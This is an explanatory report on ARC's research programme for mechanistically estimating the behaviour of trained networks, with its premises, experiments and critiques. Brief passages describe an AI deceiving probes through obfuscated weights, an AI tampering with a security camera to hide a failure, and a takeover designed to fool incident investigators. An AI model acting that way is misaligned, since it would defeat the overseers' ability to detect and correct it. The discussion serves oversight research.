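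ARC has become more definite about how much the advice should cover. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), an ARC researcher explains that a network with a trillion parameters should need a single explanation of about the same size, learned over the course of training. Together with the weights, this explanation should be enough to answer typical questions about the network, though a very specific question may need some extra advice. The estimator's computation would handle unstructured details. An earlier plan involved deciding which behaviours to explain and which to accept as brute facts. The newer plan is clearer, but it requires the explanation to cover all the learned structure.

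An analysis of real data also has to learn something from examples, because nobody can write down the distribution of inputs. Winer accepts this as long as the analysis of the network itself remains mechanistic. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean whose true value is zero, estimating the mean from T examples and then calculating the average ReLU output gives an error variance of about 0.25/T, compared with 0.34/T from averaging the outputs directly. When estimating the probability that an input exceeds 3, the first method's error variance is about 69 times smaller than that of direct averaging. This advantage depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian, but the inputs to a language model have no such simple form.

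### Structure plus randomness

Advice could also be a new probability distribution for the weights. Trained weights are very unusual as independent Gaussian draws, but they might be typical draws from some more structured distribution. Wu and colleagues compare this to the mathematical technique of splitting an object into a structured part and a random part. Training would have selected the structured part to reduce the loss, and the estimator could treat the rest much as it treats a random network.

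In the simplest case, the distribution is that of a Gaussian matrix plus a known rank-one change. Two vectors describe this change, and at width 4,096 they contain 8,192 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the whole matrix.

ARC has studied the related problem of estimating the probability that a random input has a non-negative dot product with every one of k given vectors. This is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. *Competing with sampling* reports a solution for vectors drawn uniformly from all directions. ARC believes it has also solved the case where the vectors come from a Gaussian with one special direction, apart from some details. It has no solution for Gaussians with arbitrary covariances and lists vectors chosen by a learning algorithm as an open problem.

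Language models probably need much more than one special direction. Long training changes nearly every direction of their weight matrices at least a little, and deleting random-looking singular values can badly damage the models. A structured distribution that described only the outliers would therefore leave out parts of the weights that the network uses. The random part also couldn't be W0 in a model where weight decay has removed almost all of W0.

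Compression is one possible way to find the right distribution. ARC calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to its length. The proposal is to first find an estimator that works without advice for every program that can't be compressed this way. For a compressible program, the advice would be its compressed form, which the estimator would analyze instead. The hope is that any structure that could make the estimator inaccurate also allows a shorter description of the program.

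ARC doesn't think this works exactly as stated, and gives the example of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a network applies such a function to its own weights, and the result determines its behaviour. Someone could try about a trillion random sets of weights until the function returned 40 zeros in a row. The chosen weights would still look random, and rebuilding them from the rule "the first set that gives 40 zeros" would take another trillion attempts. The weights therefore have no efficient compression of this kind, but the string of zeros that controls the behaviour does. ARC suggests that in such cases the method may need to compress the function's output instead of the weights.

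An explaining algorithm that ran alongside the search would have access to information about how the weights were chosen. But the estimator might be unable to verify this information, and ARC accepts that the estimator may have to use the explanation unverified. The guarantee in the train-and-explain version covers average accuracy over training runs, so it doesn't depend on checking each explanation.

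Winer relates the same idea to sophistication, the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which a given object is typical. A random string has low sophistication, because "a random string of this length" describes everything important about it. Running time matters too. For AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all the weights, but recovering the weights from this short description means repeating the training. Winer suggests that advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He describes these ideas as half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

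### A random hidden layer with a trained output

ARC's first serious work on trained weights concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into this layer keep their random initial values, and gradient descent trains only the weights v that combine the hidden neurons into a single sum. A final activation function turns this sum into the output. As in lazy training, the hidden features never change, so this should be one of the easiest trained networks to analyze.

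Low-order cumulants can fail even here. The estimator has to work for any v, and ARC points out that some choices of v make the higher-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones. For example, let u be one standard Gaussian input. With a suitable activation function and enough hidden neurons, v can make the sum very close to

u³ − 3u.

This distribution has mean 0, variance 6 and third cumulant 0, so a method that stops at the third order cannot distinguish it from a Gaussian. But its fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance is 90, while a Gaussian's is 0. If the final activation is a ReLU, the Gaussian approximation gives an average output of 0.977, which is 29% above the correct value of 0.755, even though every hidden weight still has its initial value.

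ARC instead writes the sum as a combination of Hermite polynomials in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a d-dimensional table. With 100 inputs, the degree-three table has a million entries. These tables serve as the advice, and they fit within the allowed length if the hidden layer is wide enough for the accuracy required. ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent.

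Each cumulant of the sum is then an infinite series of products of these tables. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, the algorithm has enough time to approximate the series by brute force. For less extreme widths, it needs an efficient way to calculate the important terms and skip the negligible ones. ARC reported partial progress on this in 2025. It also noted that the method might be slower than sampling in practice, and that training both layers would be a further problem.

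### AlgZoo

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent most of its effort on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. If h is the vector of hidden activity and x the next number, each step replaces h with

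ReLU(A · h + b · x),

and a final matrix C turns h into a score for each position. The input numbers are independent standard Gaussians, and the aim is to deduce how often the network is right.

| Hidden neurons | List length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood; estimate roughly matches sampling |
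| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no estimate that matches sampling |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two scores is linear within each of six regions of the input plane. ARC analyzed each region and deduced an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC also checked this explanation with what it calls surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of apparent coincidence an explanation relies on. The total was about 40 bits, including 22 for two pairs of coefficients that were almost exactly equal. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into training it. The comparison is approximate because nobody knows the number of bits of selection exactly.

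The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every one soon becomes impractical. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter network, and looked for neurons with a recognizable function in the 432-parameter one. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Another records how much the latest number raises that maximum. A third approximately gives the gap between the overall maximum and the latest number. Two more calculate maxima that leave out one of the earlier numbers, again relative to the latest number, which helps to identify the second largest.

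ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade network. It also had no way to account for the errors in its approximate descriptions. ARC therefore couldn't deduce the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from knowing what some of its neurons do.

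Sampling is a hard baseline to match because each run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. With 10,000 runs, or about 29 million multiplications, sampling estimates the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's open challenge is to match that precision with a mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation. A method could get one network right by luck, so ARC suggests testing it on many copies with noise added to the weights, or on networks trained from different seeds. ARC would regard success on the 432-parameter network as a major research breakthrough.

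AlgZoo is not a direct test of whether the analysis of wide random networks can be carried through training. A network with 16 neurons does little of the averaging that makes sums Gaussian, and reusing the same weights at every time step breaks another assumption of cumulant propagation. ARC has not yet solved narrow or recurrent networks even with random weights, so the difficulty could come from the network's size and architecture as well as from training. A wide network of the kind cumulant propagation already handles, trained for only a few steps, would be a better test of the inductive step.

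## The argument for reaching models of safety interest, premise by premise

ARC hopes to extend its analysis of wide random networks to models that could do serious harm. The argument that this is possible has five main premises:

1. Researchers can analyse random networks well enough at realistic depths and in realistic architectures.
2. The disorder of a random network persists in the trained one, and training adds structure to it.
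3. This structure enters in steps that an algorithm can record as they happen.
4. Finding the explanation costs about as much as training the network.
5. The method still works with real data, with attention, and through the later stages of training that shape how a deployed model behaves.

The argument has two versions, which rely on these premises differently. One requires the final weights to be near W0, so that the trained network is a random network plus a small correction. The other, which ARC proposes, allows the weights to end up anywhere, as long as the analysis can follow them there step by step.

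| Premise | Final weights near W0 | Followable path from W0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random networks | Needed | Needed at the start, and later for whatever stays disordered |
| 2. Persistent disorder | Strong form: the original values mostly survive | Weak form: whatever the explanation omits behaves as if random |
| 3. Recordable steps | Not needed if someone saved W0, because subtraction gives the total change | Essential |
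| 4. Affordable explanation | Easier, if the total change is small and simple | Essential |
| 5. Real data, attention, later training | Needed | Needed |

The first version looks untenable for large models with long training runs, since weight decay can remove nearly all of W0. Even when the weights stay close to W0, a single large weight or a rank-one change can make a random-network analysis badly wrong. The premises below therefore matter mainly for the second version.

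### Random networks at realistic depth

Premise 1 has the most direct evidence, from ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge. Sampling did best in Phase 1, where the networks had 32 layers of width 256. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the contestants' write-ups with help from a language model. One new mechanistic method kept a compressed description of the fourth-order cumulants, and its error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of third-order cumulant propagation. But its error was still about eight times that of a sampling rule that spread its inputs evenly over all directions.

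Another contestant tested how well an estimate could do given the exact means and covariances of every layer. That estimate would have ranked only about fifth on the leaderboard at the time, so calculating those statistics more accurately would not have been enough to win. Mechanistic analysis still helped when combined with sampling. One team used an approximate calculation of the first nine layers to correct a sampled estimate, which reduced the error by about 18%.

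Cumulant propagation did much better in Phase 2, where the networks had 16 layers of width 1,024. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order method that ranked about tenth while the round was open. It used a quarter of the allowed computation and had a mean squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. Infinite-width theory gives an output at that depth a variance of about 0.07 over inputs, so ordinary sampling with the same computation (about 16,500 runs) would have an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, some 200 times higher. The better sampling rules from Phase 1 would narrow this gap but probably not close it.

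Premise 1 therefore seems fairly safe for wide MLPs of moderate depth, but it is much less certain for other architectures. The Alignment Research Center lists random convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent networks as open problems, and expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs. Recurrent networks use the same weights at every step and can in principle do any computation, so complicated structure is more likely to arise in them by chance. A language model writing a long answer also reuses its weights for every token and reads its own earlier output, so it may be hard for the same reason.

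Wu and colleagues also leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the weights are correlated or non-Gaussian. Trained weights are usually both, so solving this problem for randomly drawn weights would be a useful step from the base case toward real training.

### Whether the disorder persists

In the online discussion of the Challenge, Christiano argued that trained models still contain all the messiness of random ones, along with much richer structure. If so, a method that can't handle random networks is very unlikely to work on trained ones. He pointed out that interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour and then have to call the rest complicated and messy, which leaves it unclear whether they have understood the important part. He made an exception for heavily overtrained networks, which can settle into a simple algorithm.

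This is a good reason to study random networks first, but it doesn't show that the same methods will work on the messy part of a trained network. One commenter distinguished two kinds of random-looking mess and expected the errors in analysing trained models to have more structure than Gaussian noise. The commenter thought this structure could produce more adversarial behaviour but might also make the errors easier to examine efficiently.

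Suppose an estimator ignores 10,000 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and their total typically has a magnitude of about 1. If training has made 52.5% of them positive, the total averages 5. This bias is very hard to see in a small group of terms, because 100 terms would include 52 or 53 positive ones on average, well within the range expected by chance. Lazy training similarly works through many tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction.

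Many trained weight matrices keep a random-looking bulk, as Christiano's claim would suggest. But networks that memorized random labels seem to have stored information in directions that passed a test for randomness, and deleting random-looking singular values from language models often hurt their performance. Disorder plausibly persists through training, but there is little support for the stronger assumption that an estimator can treat everything random-looking as if training had not changed it.

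The followable-path version could still hold despite this objection. A slight bias across thousands of terms may be invisible in the finished weights but obvious in the updates that created it. In lazy training, for example, the kernel formula gives the sum of all the small changes, so there is no need to examine each one. A weak form of premise 2 may therefore be enough if premise 3 holds.

### Recording structure as it forms

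A complete record of training is easy to keep in principle, because the data, the training program and the random seed determine the final weights, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. An explaining algorithm with access to all three has the information it needs, but it may lack a way to recognize which changes matter and summarize them in a limited space.

A model with a trillion weights that trains for 500,000 steps undergoes up to 5 × 10¹⁷ individual weight changes. ARC wants an explanation with about as many parameters as the model, so the explanation could keep only about one number for every 500,000 changes. What to keep would also have to be chosen before it is clear which early changes later training will build on.

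ARC's main reason for watching training is the cryptographic argument that a scrambled program can hide how it works from anyone who has only the finished code. Cryptographers call this kind of scrambling indistinguishability obfuscation. Its formal guarantee is that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient method can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Similarly, anyone who watches two large prime numbers being multiplied knows both factors, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to find them.

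Winer concludes from this argument that monitoring training is necessary to build probes that remain reliable against a model that might deceive them. Wu and colleagues also think analysing learned or adversarially chosen weights will probably require access to the process that selected them.

Even if that access is necessary in the worst case, it may not be enough. For instance, someone could train a network to imitate a scrambled program. The record would show how the network learned to imitate it, but not how the original program worked.

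David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and published a critique of its plans after leaving, also raises a practical objection. A company might continue training a base model it made years earlier, when nobody was recording an explanation. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC thought this could make the plan fail, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. A company that had saved its data, code and random seeds could repeat the original run instead, but that would cost about as much as training a new model.

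### The cost of an explanation

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the plan as depending on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely right. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds.

The first bet resembles what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". For example, mathematicians have good reason to expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, though no one has proved it. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/log N. If the primality of two neighbouring odd numbers were roughly independent, the number of such pairs up to N would grow in proportion to N/(log N)², which has no upper limit. ARC hopes that similar arguments can explain the behaviour of neural networks, though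 most would be far too long for a person to read.

Matolcsi is doubtful even about mathematics. His example is the Hadamard conjecture, the claim that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason why. ARC is therefore committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that they missed.

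Christiano's evidence for the second bet is that mathematicians, working by hand, have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. He hopes that gradient descent, which finds much more complicated phenomena, can find their explanations too. But the eventual success of many explanations is little evidence of how much effort they took compared with discovering the phenomena. The historical record may also be biased, because people remember and teach the phenomena they managed to explain.

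How fast the compute needed to explain a network grows with model size matters more than the amount needed for a small model. If explaining a network trained with 10¹⁸ operations takes as much compute as training it, but explanation compute grows as the 1.2 power of training compute, then explaining a network trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 40 times as much compute as training it. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

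Matolcsi's central objection is about capacity allocation, his term for deciding where an explanation should use its limited space and computation. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A good explanation of the world would connect the two facts. If the explanation were trained to make such connections, it might use up its capacity on Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never cover the part of the model that is deceiving people.

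At the time, ARC planned to design a measure of explanation quality that would put the important parts first. Matolcsi saw no way to build one. He also considered starting from a slow but reliable catastrophe detector and working backwards to find the parts of the model that could trigger it. This would narrow the search, but he knew of no method for tracing the detector's output back through the model.

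In his 2026 replies, Christiano says ARC no longer expects to need capacity allocation for purely computational questions, because the single explanation it now wants would cover all the learned structure in the model.

This answers the objection about priorities by making the task larger. Christiano accepts that the new plan looks much more ambitious, but says ARC can find out sooner whether it works. The plan also doesn't fully answer another of Matolcsi's concerns. Gradient descent learns whatever lowers the model's loss, and a model's hidden intentions may have little effect on its loss. An explanation found in a similar way could describe the model's useful abilities well and still miss those intentions. An explanation that covered all the learned structure would solve this problem, but ARC has not yet shown how to find one.

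### Real data and outside tools

Random networks with Gaussian inputs are a purely mathematical subject. Language models learn from text, and some of what they learn has no explanation inside the model. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities. His example is GPT-2 predicting "Obama" after "Barack", which it does because the two words usually appeared together in its training data, and an explanation of the network can't be expected to include the history of American politics.

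It is difficult to decide which empirical regularities an analyst may accept without explanation. If an analyst could also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to", the method would leave unexplained the behaviour that needed explaining. Matolcsi considered this the problem most likely to make ARC's programme fail. An ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone it, but later agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data.

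Christiano responds by separating facts about the data from facts about the computation. In 2025, ARC still expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now wants to explain those too. In a chess program, for example, the method should be able to deduce how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning against a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out games. The method would rely on observation only for facts about an unknown input distribution.

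He also wants these observed facts to be as simple as possible. A few parameters can represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", while the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that preferred simple facts would therefore have to derive the model's good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's own computation. This is a reasonable way to decide which facts to accept from observation, but ARC has not tested it. Christiano expects ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

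Winer treats models and data differently because training has optimized the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature that way. This reason is weaker when the data includes text that people or other AI systems wrote to manipulate the model. A generative network could replace real data by producing the inputs from Gaussian noise, which would make the distribution mathematically exact. But that network would have learned from real data, so someone would have to explain it too.

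Models also rely on things outside their weights, such as a Python interpreter or the internet, and these tools partly explain their success. Christiano proposes learning facts such as "the calculator gives correct answers" by training a separate description of the environment to make predictions. He admits that a version of the capacity allocation problem returns here, since someone has to decide which facts about the environment to include. He suggests learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, which should cover everything the model could have learned from the same signal.

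Other agents are a harder case. People often explain events by assuming that competent agents are pursuing their goals, as when someone expects food in a shop because its employees know how to stock shelves. Matolcsi points out that this kind of explanation is dangerous when the agent is an AI. If an AI is good at protecting a diamond, a security camera will show the diamond in place, but it would show the same thing if the AI had tampered with the camera. Christiano agrees, and says ARC's method would offer no guarantee about new AI systems that an aligned model might build.

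### Attention and later training

Attention creates a more technical problem. An MLP layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, while an attention layer calculates how much weight to give each token from the tokens themselves. It exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If the scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the exponential of a typical score is about 1, but the average exponential is about 90. Half of that average comes from scores above 9, which occur about once in 740 cases.

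To get even an average right, an estimator has to describe the far tail of the attention scores accurately, and Gaussian approximations are least reliable there. Dividing by the total limits the final weights, but it also makes the weight on each token depend on all the others. ARC's early experiments on small transformers are only weak evidence that an analysis can follow a distribution through attention, because the best internal method Hilton described used little more than the last layer's activity.

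It is also not obvious what the explanation should explain during pretraining. According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that it should explain why the model predicts text well, in enough detail that later training can turn it into an explanation of any specific behaviour. This could work, because pretraining gives a model general abilities that relatively brief further training can direct to particular tasks, and an explanation of those abilities might be just as adaptable. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory but finds the prospect daunting.

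The later stages might be easier to follow in one respect, since fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly. A version of the argument that requires weights to stay near their starting point could work there, starting from the pretrained weights, but only if someone had already explained the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning complicates this because the model's actions affect what it sees next, so a small change in its weights can change the distribution of inputs that the analysis started from.

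Even a successful method would not directly show that a model had a dangerous goal. In Christiano's description, an analyst might use it to estimate the probability that something would look badly wrong to people investigating an incident. The estimate should rise sharply if the model started trying to take over, but it wouldn't rise if the takeover would also deceive the investigators. Christiano says this case will require further conceptual work.

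### Odds and concessions

Winer says ARC's researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure to find good examples would be a serious warning sign. ARC has also spent very little time on real data. It also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which would help against deception, but Winer says he can't begin to explain how that would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

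Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining the small AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to separate learning about the environment from analysing the model, and to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

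This estimate is consistent with his view of the second bet. For example, if tractable explanations had a 40% chance, an overall chance of 10% would imply a 25% chance that everything else worked out, including finishing in time. Matolcsi recalls that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it approximately zero. He thought the research might produce a useful technique even if the plan failed.

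A 10% chance of success can justify the work if success would be valuable. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. Including smaller benefits, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

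### Starting somewhere else

Some researchers would prefer to begin with trained networks. Several participants in the Challenge discussion asked for a contest on trained MLPs, where other techniques might work and the results would be closer to the real goal. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". ARC replied that such a contest would be difficult to design. If the trained networks were produced in a fixed way, contestants could use a lot of computation beforehand to train a model to predict the answers from the weights, and mechanistic methods would have trouble beating it.

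That is a good reason not to rank the two kinds of method on one leaderboard, but not a reason to avoid trained networks in research. Starting with them would test premises 2 and 3 much sooner. When a commenter asked for evidence supporting the decision to start with random networks, ARC cited examples where its matching sampling principle seems to hold, the lack of convincing counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning. It described the specific research plan as a judgment call.

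Another commenter proposal is to change the architecture to bilinear MLPs and related transformers, which replace functions such as ReLU with multiplication. A bilinear neuron computes (a · x)(b · x) for two weight vectors a and b. With standard Gaussian inputs, its average output is exactly a · b, whether the weights are random or trained. Even when the inputs are not Gaussian, the average depends only on their means and covariances. A ReLU neuron's average output depends on the full distribution of the weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers of a ReLU network need an approximation.

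But depth soon makes the exact calculation impractical. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the network's polynomial, so after 32 layers the degree is about 4 billion. An estimator would still need a rule for which terms it could safely drop, and training could make any of them important. ARC replied that similar mathematical structures already appear in its algorithm, and that it was studying them separately because harder cases of ordinary MLPs seem to require them. An easier architecture might therefore help with premise 1, but the companies that build the most capable models would also have to adopt it.
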